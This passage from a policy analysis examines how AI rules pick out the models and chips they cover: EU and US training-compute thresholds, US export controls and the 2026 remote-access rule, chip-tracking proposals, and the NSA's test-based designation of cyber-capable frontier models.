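The Commission preferred a fraction to a fixed number because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed number and would have treated a covered model as a new one after 3 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning. That is close to a third of the original training compute for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, but 3 per cent for one trained with 10²⁷, for which the EU test would require 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations.

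The one-third test keeps small businesses outside the law's scope, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet it. The test is a poor measure of risk because removing a model's safeguards can take very little compute. Ansari found that fine-tuning defeats the protections built into a model, although controls on the platform that runs the model can still work.

The test can also miss a model whose training is split between two companies. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2.9 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.19 × 10²⁵ would be above the systemic-risk threshold if a single company had done all the work. But the second company has used slightly less than a third of the original compute, and its work doesn't count towards the first company's total, so neither would have to notify the Commission under the indicative test. The Commission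 could still assess the case individually, since the test isn't a hard rule.

### Whether the guidelines have changed

The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines in 2026. In August 2026 its download page still listed only the version of 18 July 2025 (European Commission, *Riktlinjer om omfattningen av skyldigheterna för leverantörer av AI-modeller för allmänna ändamål* (2025), the Swedish edition of the page). Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but it describes the same 10²³ criterion.

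The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone the rules on high-risk systems. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models on 2 August 2026.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider could therefore argue in court that the Commission counts compute wrongly, but this would be very risky because the Commission has said it will base enforcement on its own interpretation.

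### The American threshold

American rules generally use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Biden's Executive Order 14110 applied it to reports on individual models, and it remains in state law even though the order was revoked.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has begun training such a model, so the law can apply before training ends. A frontier developer has heavier duties if it counts as large, meaning that it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

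The law doesn't specify how to treat synthetic data, failed training runs or the parent of a distilled model. These gaps matter more because the law has no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal, so a Californian developer whose model is above 10²⁶ operations cannot escape the definition by proving that the model has unexceptional capabilities. But California's threshold is ten times higher than the EU's, so it affects fewer developers, and most of them can afford legal advice on what counts.

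New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, with a separate rule for distilled models. It defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent a total of more than $100 million on computing for such models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, replaces the spending test with California's revenue threshold of $500 million.

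The original $100 million cost test would have exempted larger and larger training runs as computing became cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, so a run of that size could already have fallen below the threshold. At that price, a developer would have needed roughly 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations to reach it. Costs also depend on whether a company rents or owns its chips. New York addressed this by pricing compute at average market rates for cloud computing, though someone would still have had to calculate that average.

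Using revenue gives companies the same test in both states, but a start-up may raise billions from investors and train a very large model before it sells anything. In California, its compute would still make it a frontier developer, but it would avoid the heavier duties until its revenue reached the threshold.

Llama 3.1 405B falls between the European and American training-compute thresholds. EU law presumes that the model carries systemic risk, while California law doesn't classify it as a frontier model, regardless of Meta's revenue. Neither threshold is based on a finding that danger begins at that amount of compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that training compute for notable models grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, a developer whose largest training run was at the European threshold would reach the American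 one in about a year and a half.

### How many models are above each threshold

Most counts of models above a compute threshold come from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates training compute from what developers disclose. It had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's article on the Commission's guidelines, *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Some of these will be specialised models that the EU doesn't regard as general-purpose.

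Epoch had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. Far fewer had passed 10²⁶ by then, and xAI's Grok 3 was among the most likely to have done so. Both totals will have risen since. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶.

The ranges are wide partly because developers of the leading models rarely publish how much compute they use. Governments also rely on developers for this information. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to check the figures companies report.

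### Does compute find the right models?

Supporters of compute thresholds value compute because it can be known early and checked by outsiders. They rarely claim that it measures danger. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also argues that larger runs deserve scrutiny because they can produce abilities nobody predicted. For example, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely add or multiply, and the ability appeared quite suddenly when training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations.

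Some researchers think such jumps are an illusion created by scoring that gives no credit for nearly correct answers. The article argues that sometimes only complete success matters, as when a self-driving car either crashes or doesn't. That seems right, but it only partly supports using thresholds. If dangerous abilities arrive suddenly, there is good reason to examine each larger model closely, but no way to know in advance that a threshold is low enough to catch the first model that has them.

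Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed threshold. Her examples included small recent models that outperformed much larger ones from a year or two earlier because they used better data and methods.

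Ansari reports that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways a developer can get around a training-compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, expanding an existing model into a larger one, and using unusually large amounts of inference compute. A careful definition of cumulative compute can largely address the first three, at least where the developer can find out how much compute went into the models and components it reused. It can't address the fourth, because inference happens when people use the model, after training.

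Adding inference compute to the total would not solve this. A popular system's inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude, but most of it comes from huge numbers of people asking ordinary questions, so the total would measure popularity. Capability depends on how much compute the model can usefully spend on one difficult task, and no existing threshold is based on that.

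A model trained with less compute can be more capable than one trained with more. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, yet GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had found that it could improve a smaller model more quickly through additional training in reasoning than by making the main training run larger. Epoch thought the reversal would probably be temporary, because developers would eventually scale up reasoning training as well. Even a temporary reversal is a problem for a compute threshold, because a new model could fall below the threshold while its weaker predecessor exceeds it.

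Supporters reply that compute is only a first filter. It needs to let few dangerous models through and stop only a manageable number of harmless ones, which it can do without ranking models correctly.

The reply works well for harmless models above the threshold if crossing it brings few obligations. Biden's order mainly required developers to report information, so wrongly including a harmless model wasted some of its developer's time. The EU attaches heavier obligations to its compute threshold. Its full systemic-risk duties begin when a model's training compute crosses 10²⁵ floating-point operations, before regulators have assessed what the model can do, and continue while the provider contests the classification. The EU thus classifies the model provisionally by compute and examines it more closely later, if the provider asks.

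The reply is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because they get no closer examination unless the law provides another way to cover them. EU law does, since the Commission can designate a model on other evidence. California's SB 53 doesn't let officials add a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its test results. A developer that has already trained a model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, so duties that apply to the whole company continue. But a newcomer with an efficient and dangerous model could stay outside the law entirely. The filter argument therefore supports the EU's use of compute to find models more strongly than California's, even though the EU's threshold is cruder and carries heavier consequences.

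## Monitoring chips and data centres

Governments can also regulate the hardware that developers use. Chips are easier to check than a developer's estimate of its own training compute, because a few companies design the best AI chips, one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of them, and they pass through customs. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has required licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China. BIS has changed these rules several times since, often because companies had found products or business arrangements that the previous version didn't cover.

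### Measuring a chip

BIS rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The National Law Review (2026) gives the definition as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, times the bit length of the operation. Each such step is one multiplication and one addition, so doubling the rate gives ordinary operations per second. BIS counts these in trillions:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

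Nvidia's H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

The H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is the same (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). Without the bit length, a chip's rating would depend on which number format the manufacturer quoted. If a chip's formats give different results, BIS uses the highest. The speeds are the manufacturer's theoretical peaks, and real training runs fall well short of them.

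The October 2022 rule used almost the same calculation but did not name it. A chip needed a licence if it both scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100, Nvidia's leading chip when the rule was drafted, just met both conditions. It scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing speed as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It then modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. The H800 scored more than three times the performance limit but was still legal to sell, because the rule applied only to chips that met both the performance and data-transfer thresholds. The slower connections made large training runs less efficient, but engineers could work around much of that. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on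 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) amended the 2022 rule. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explained that BIS replaced the interconnect speed criterion with performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its silicon area in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a performance density of about 19.4.

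Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a manufacturer could split a powerful design into several small chips, each below 4,800, for the customer to reconnect. BIS also required exporters to notify it before shipping somewhat weaker chips, which fell in what Mondaq calls a "gray zone". That zone began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2.

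Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below both limits. But it could read its memory faster than an H100 can. When a language model writes an answer, the chip often spends more time fetching the model's parameters than calculating with them, so the H20 was good at running trained models despite its low TPP. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for other chips with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth. BIS had dropped interconnect speed from its formula eighteen months earlier, and the new requirement made it a criterion again.

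A formula that precisely limits one property of a chip can give companies a reason to improve the others. Limiting more properties makes this harder, but engineers can still design chips to any published limit. The gray zone was a reasonable answer because it let BIS see borderline products before deciding what to do about them, but it should have started lower.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed the rules for some stronger chips in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider certain exports to China case by case instead of presuming that they will refuse them. The change covers Nvidia's H200, which has the same total processing performance as the H100 but more and faster memory. The text in the Federal Register limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to customers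 for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' performance before export.

### Counting chips by country

Limiting the performance of individual chips doesn't limit a buyer's total computing power, because enough weaker chips can match a smaller number of strong ones. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, therefore capped the combined total processing performance (TPP) of the chips that a country could import.

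The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could import without a cap, and exports to arms-embargoed countries such as China faced a presumption of refusal. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That equals about 50,000 H100s. A government that gave the United States security commitments could get up to twice as much.

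Customers could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s, without a licence under an exception for small orders, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Large cloud companies could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad if they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. The rule also required licences to export the parameters of unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025).

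BIS announced in May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule, so none of this took effect in practice. The announcement left exporters unsure about older controls that the rule had restated, including the licence requirement for selling chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the announcement had created an opening for such sales.

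On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that these sales need a licence. Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Data centres that had already received chips did not have to stop using them.

### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies could also rent computing time on chips in other countries. The National Law Review reports that four Southeast Asian countries became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened, and suggests that much of this capacity served Chinese customers.

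The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, meaning it took effect before the public had commented. BIS announced it on 15 November 2026 and published it on 19 November, when it came into force. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The terms had not changed by 3 December, when Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) summarised them.

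A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (total processing performance, summed over all the chips involved). Knowledge includes being aware that this is highly probable. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

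The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States. The National Law Review points out that chips installed in an American data centre have not been exported, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent them without a licence under this rule.

The capacity of several data centres counts together if they share resources and workloads as a single whole, including over digital links. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting one cluster between two buildings.

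**Changes of use.** An operator also needs a licence if its data centre starts serving covered companies above the threshold after the chips have arrived, even if the operator had no part in importing them. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

**Customer checks.** Suppliers must obtain information about the data centre's own know-your-customer checks, including whether covered persons directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This presumption is meant to prevent anyone from evading the rule by withholding information.

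The checks can extend beyond a data centre's direct customers to the companies those customers serve. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) confirms that the rule covers, for example, a Singaporean customer that trains models for a Chinese company.

**Recommender systems.** No licence is needed for computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social media company shows its users. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates new content does not qualify, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But the same chips can also train a language model, and the exemption depends on what the customer tells the operator about its work.

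Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence regardless of who will use them, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers chips more likely to reach prohibited users through these countries than through most others. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month on the parties, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the destination. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, which BIS's summary of the rule doesn't mention, possibly because the rule also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, one of which includes the Emirates.

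The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their designs made abroad, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

Dividing the threshold by the H100's rating gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can therefore give covered companies access to 757 H100s without a licence, or to 333 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

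| Limit | Applies to | TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 chip rule | One chip | 4,800 | 0.3 |
| Remote-access rule (2026) | Access for covered companies at one data centre or linked group | 12 million | 757 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, small orders | One customer in a year | 26.9 million | 1,699 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, default allocation | One country | 790 million | about 50,000 |

To compare the cap with a training-compute threshold, it has to be turned back into operations. At 16 bits per number, 12,000,000 TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. At 40 per cent utilisation, reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would take:

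10²⁵ ÷ (7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 386 days

Reaching 10²⁶ would take more than ten years. A company that wants to compete with the leading American developers can't wait that long, so the cap effectively keeps the largest training runs out of a single rented data centre.

The cap doesn't prevent useful training. Developers increasingly train with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the operations per second without changing the TPP and could cut a year of training to about six months. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours to train V3 on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. On 757 of those chips, the same training would take about five months. V3 was among the best openly available models when DeepSeek released it in December 2024. A company could also use capacity below the cap to fine-tune an existing model, write synthetic training data or serve customers.

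The cap limits how fast developers can train a model but not how long they can train it, so its effect depends on how much a delay matters. Slowing Chinese developers down may be enough if the aim is to keep them behind the leaders. But the cap can only postpone their building a model with a particular dangerous ability, and more efficient training methods will shorten the delay.

The threshold refers to access for covered "companies", in the plural, so five unrelated Chinese start-ups renting 200 H100s each from the same data centre would together exceed it. A single company that rented 700 from each of four unconnected data centres would apparently not exceed it, provided it ran separate jobs at each. If it connected the sites to train one model, they would probably count as linked, but each operator would see only its own part. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold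 and the aggregation rules.

The threshold is also low in terms of electricity. A cluster of 757 H100s, with its servers and cooling, needs a little over 1 megawatt. By contrast, BIS guidance from May 2025 had focused exporters' attention on data centres above 10 megawatts.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

Export-control law covers goods, software and technology, and someone who rents a remote computer receives none of these. BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computational capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access. WilmerHale notes that Congress has not passed the bill and concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the new rule.

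For new shipments, BIS can reasonably reply that the licence requirement applies to the export of a chip, which the law plainly covers, and that export controls have long depended on how the buyer intends to use the goods.

BIS's legal position is weaker for chips already installed abroad. It treats a change in the data centre's customers as a "transfer (in-country)" of the hardware, even though the chips don't move. Its regulations give this reading some support, because they define such a transfer to include a change of end use. A court would still have to decide whether Congress meant the term to cover selling a service. WilmerHale add that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

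BIS also claims that much of this was already illegal. The 2023 rule required a licence to export chips "for" a company based in China, wherever the chips were going. BIS now says the rule also covers chips for a data centre where a covered company is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing capacity. It says the control "is not, and has never been limited only to" chips sent to the companies themselves. It wants companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

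Law firms were surprised. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says Chinese companies had been able to rent such capacity from data centres abroad before the rule. BIS's reading of the word "for" is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with the earlier advice on cloud services, or with the request to Congress for a power that BIS now says it already had. A company facing a penalty for a deal it made in 2024 would have a good argument that it had no fair warning.

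The industry may have been paying attention to the 50 per cent mark before November. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) relayed a report that Nvidia had told cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49 per cent of new business. Under the new rule, that limit would no longer be enough for a large data centre, because 49 per cent of 10,000 H100s is 4,900, more than six times the cap.

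### Reporting training runs, clusters and customers

The remote-access rule calls for suppliers to find out who is using a data centre. Earlier American schemes would have required companies to tell the government directly.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to share their red-team results and describe the training and how they protected the model's parameters. Companies that owned a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines shared a data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could together perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

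That is about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits per number, more than a hundred times the remote-access cap. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a cluster could complete a 10²⁶ run in 29 days, so the two thresholds were consistent. But the order did not specify a bit length, and 50,000 H100s would have met the cluster threshold if it were counted in 8-bit operations. TPP avoids this ambiguity.

The Commerce Department proposed two rules in 2024 that would have turned these ideas into regular duties. The first, in January, would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when one of them trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks. The second, in September, would have required developers and cluster owners to report every quarter on training runs and clusters above the thresholds, including plans for the next six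 months. It would also have raised the network speed in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits per second.

Neither proposal was final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The quarterly reports depended on that order and lapsed because Congress had never put the reporting duty into a statute. But the cloud proposal's identity checks rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so the Commerce Department could have continued with them.

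The schemes would have given BIS reports on how chips were being used in training runs, whereas the monthly reports that suppliers now file for the five countries show where the chips went.

### Checking what companies report

All of these rules rely on companies describing their own hardware and customers. Engineers and policy researchers have proposed several ways to check those descriptions.

| Method | What it could show | How ready it is | Main weakness |
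|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who is supposed to have each chip, and where | Usable now | Somebody has to inspect the chips to catch false entries |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | First products available, with little independent testing | It cannot identify the user |
| Workload classification | Whether a cluster is probably training a model | Research | Customers can disguise their work |
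| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip has performed | Early designs | It needs tamper-resistant hardware that most existing chips lack |

**A chip registry** records the serial number, owner and site of every advanced chip, and each sale updates the entry. It is technically no harder to build than a car register. The difficult part is inspection, which is needed because a smuggler can move a chip without updating its entry.

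**A location check** can work by timing a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature that only its secret key can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A reply from Hong Kong to a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip has not gone to China. A slow reply is only weak evidence that it has, because networks are often slow. The method also fails if somebody extracts the key and uses it to reply from another machine.

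The chip industry has given mixed accounts of whether tracking chips is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors a tracking bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had assured him the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account. It has since announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for government audits (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, although software that an owner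 can tamper with provides weaker evidence of a chip's location than a key inside the chip.

Location checks help against smuggling chips but not against renting them remotely, because a chip in Malaysia has the same location whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen.

**Workload classification** means inferring what kind of job a cluster is running from signs such as power use, network traffic and running time. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while the load from serving customers rises and falls with demand. A reliable classifier could help BIS check whether a customer who claims to be running a recommender system is actually doing so. But recommender systems also need training, and a customer could add meaningless work to change the pattern.

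**On-chip metering** would come closest to measuring training compute directly. A protected counter in each chip would record the operations the chip performs, and an inspector could add up the counts across a cluster. Chips already have performance counters, but their owners control the software that reads them. A trustworthy version needs secure hardware, and chips without it would stay in use for years. Even with a perfect total, the inspector would still have to work out which operations belonged to which model.

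Objections to these methods grow stronger as the methods reveal more. A registry discloses each company's computing capacity, which competitors would like to know. Workload data can disclose a customer's research plans. Attackers might exploit any channel that lets an outsider query a chip, and foreign buyers may suspect that the channel does more than the chip's makers admit. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors.

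Manufacturers would bear most of the cost of new hardware, while inspections need staff in every country that receives chips. Electricity records are a cheap but poor alternative. Tom's Hardware, as relayed by The Vanguard USA, judged it "virtually impossible" to determine the number of accelerators at a site from power consumption alone. The records can still reveal a gross mismatch, such as a data centre that imported 10,000 chips but uses only enough electricity to run 1,000.

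### The Chip Security Act and Malaysia's disclosure plan

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for American chips sent abroad. In the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. It could choose from several kinds, including location signals, company attestations and periodic on-site audits. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*.

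The choice of mechanism could determine whether the law achieves much. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, reasonably objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for periodic rather than random audits, which could give an operator time to move or borrow chips before an inspector arrives. Attestations have the same weakness as the reports they would be checking. Timed location signals are harder to fake, but the bill calls only for techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law.

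The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reported that the last committee chairman who needed to approve the bill had done so on the day Nvidia's chief executive testified before his committee. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which has its own provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies. If Congress passes them, they may settle part of the argument about BIS's authority, at least for the future.

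Malaysia, which imports high-performance American AI chips, imposed controls on their export and transit in July 2025. On 12 November 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a new law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and how many AI chips they import. He said some tenants had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then re-exported them. The plan was then still under consideration, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

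The minister later narrowed it to chips subject to US export controls, as The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reported. His ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. Operators had never had to disclose those details, and most are bound by confidentiality agreements. Colocation companies, which rent space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own chips, may not know who uses those chips over the internet.

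The Malaysian government expects to put its data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027. The American deadline for existing data centres is in mid-February of that year, so operators will probably have to find out who their Chinese customers are and how much computing power they use before any Malaysian law requires it.

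## Using test results to decide which models a rule covers

Thresholds for compute and chips apply before anyone knows what a model can do. A rule can instead cover a model because a test has shown that it can do something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks. Such a rule can cover dangerous models that a compute threshold misses and exempt large models that are harmless. But somebody has to choose the test, run it in time and decide what score brings a model under the rule.

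The United States adopted a trigger of this kind on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order came after Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos in April. *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic limited the model to a group of approved organisations, according to *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026).

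### Executive Order 14409

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains no compute threshold.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models qualify. The director has to consult other officials, including the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but does not need their agreement.

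The same officials had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

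The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public may get the model even later. A previous draft allowed 90 days, and Tom's Hardware reports that an early version would have made the review mandatory.

Under Section 3(c), none of this authorises a mandatory licence, "preclearance" or permit. A developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule in the order, and the designation alone imposes no legal duty. Breaking Defense (2026) argued that companies still cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the benchmarking goes ahead whether or not they cooperate. That is true of models already on sale, which the NSA can test as any other customer could, but the order gives it no power to demand an unreleased model.

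The access period applies to covered models, but the NSA will usually have to test a model to find out whether it is covered. Presumably the developer hands over the model, or its own test results, when it first asks for a decision. The order does not specify whether the time spent deciding counts towards the 30 days.

The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

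### The testing agreements that already existed

The Commerce Department was testing unreleased models under agreements with developers long before the order. Its testing unit began as the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and more recently the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

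In May 2026 the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the centre had also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

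By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. ExecutiveGov reports that developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. The agreements also allow evaluators from across government to test models in classified settings. The NSA was already involved through a joint taskforce, which NIST says had members from more than ten agencies by May.

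Under these agreements, the centre tests models whose developers have signed up, and it covers biological and chemical risks as well as hacking. No score changes a model's status. The executive order created a status that depends on test results. The NSA decides which models receive it, and NIST has a consultative role. The order does not mention the agreements, so the two arrangements run side by side. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as leading unclassified evaluations, which suggests that the NSA handles the classified ones.

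The centre receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that this could lead the centre to soften its findings, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding.

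The centre has also stopped publishing its research. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the administration reportedly told the centre to stop issuing public assessments within days of the June order. The halt may not have been immediate, because NIST still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June.

### The unpublished framework

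A White House official said officials had finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House refused to disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) gives the fullest account of the framework. Companies can submit closed models, which customers can use but not download, for government review under agreed security terms. The framework does not restrict open models after their release. At the end of August, the NSA's deputy director described the agency's role in the testing but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

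The text was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the text covers among the things outsiders did not know. The text appears to have still been secret in early December. The public does not know the tasks, the passing score or the names of any designated models.

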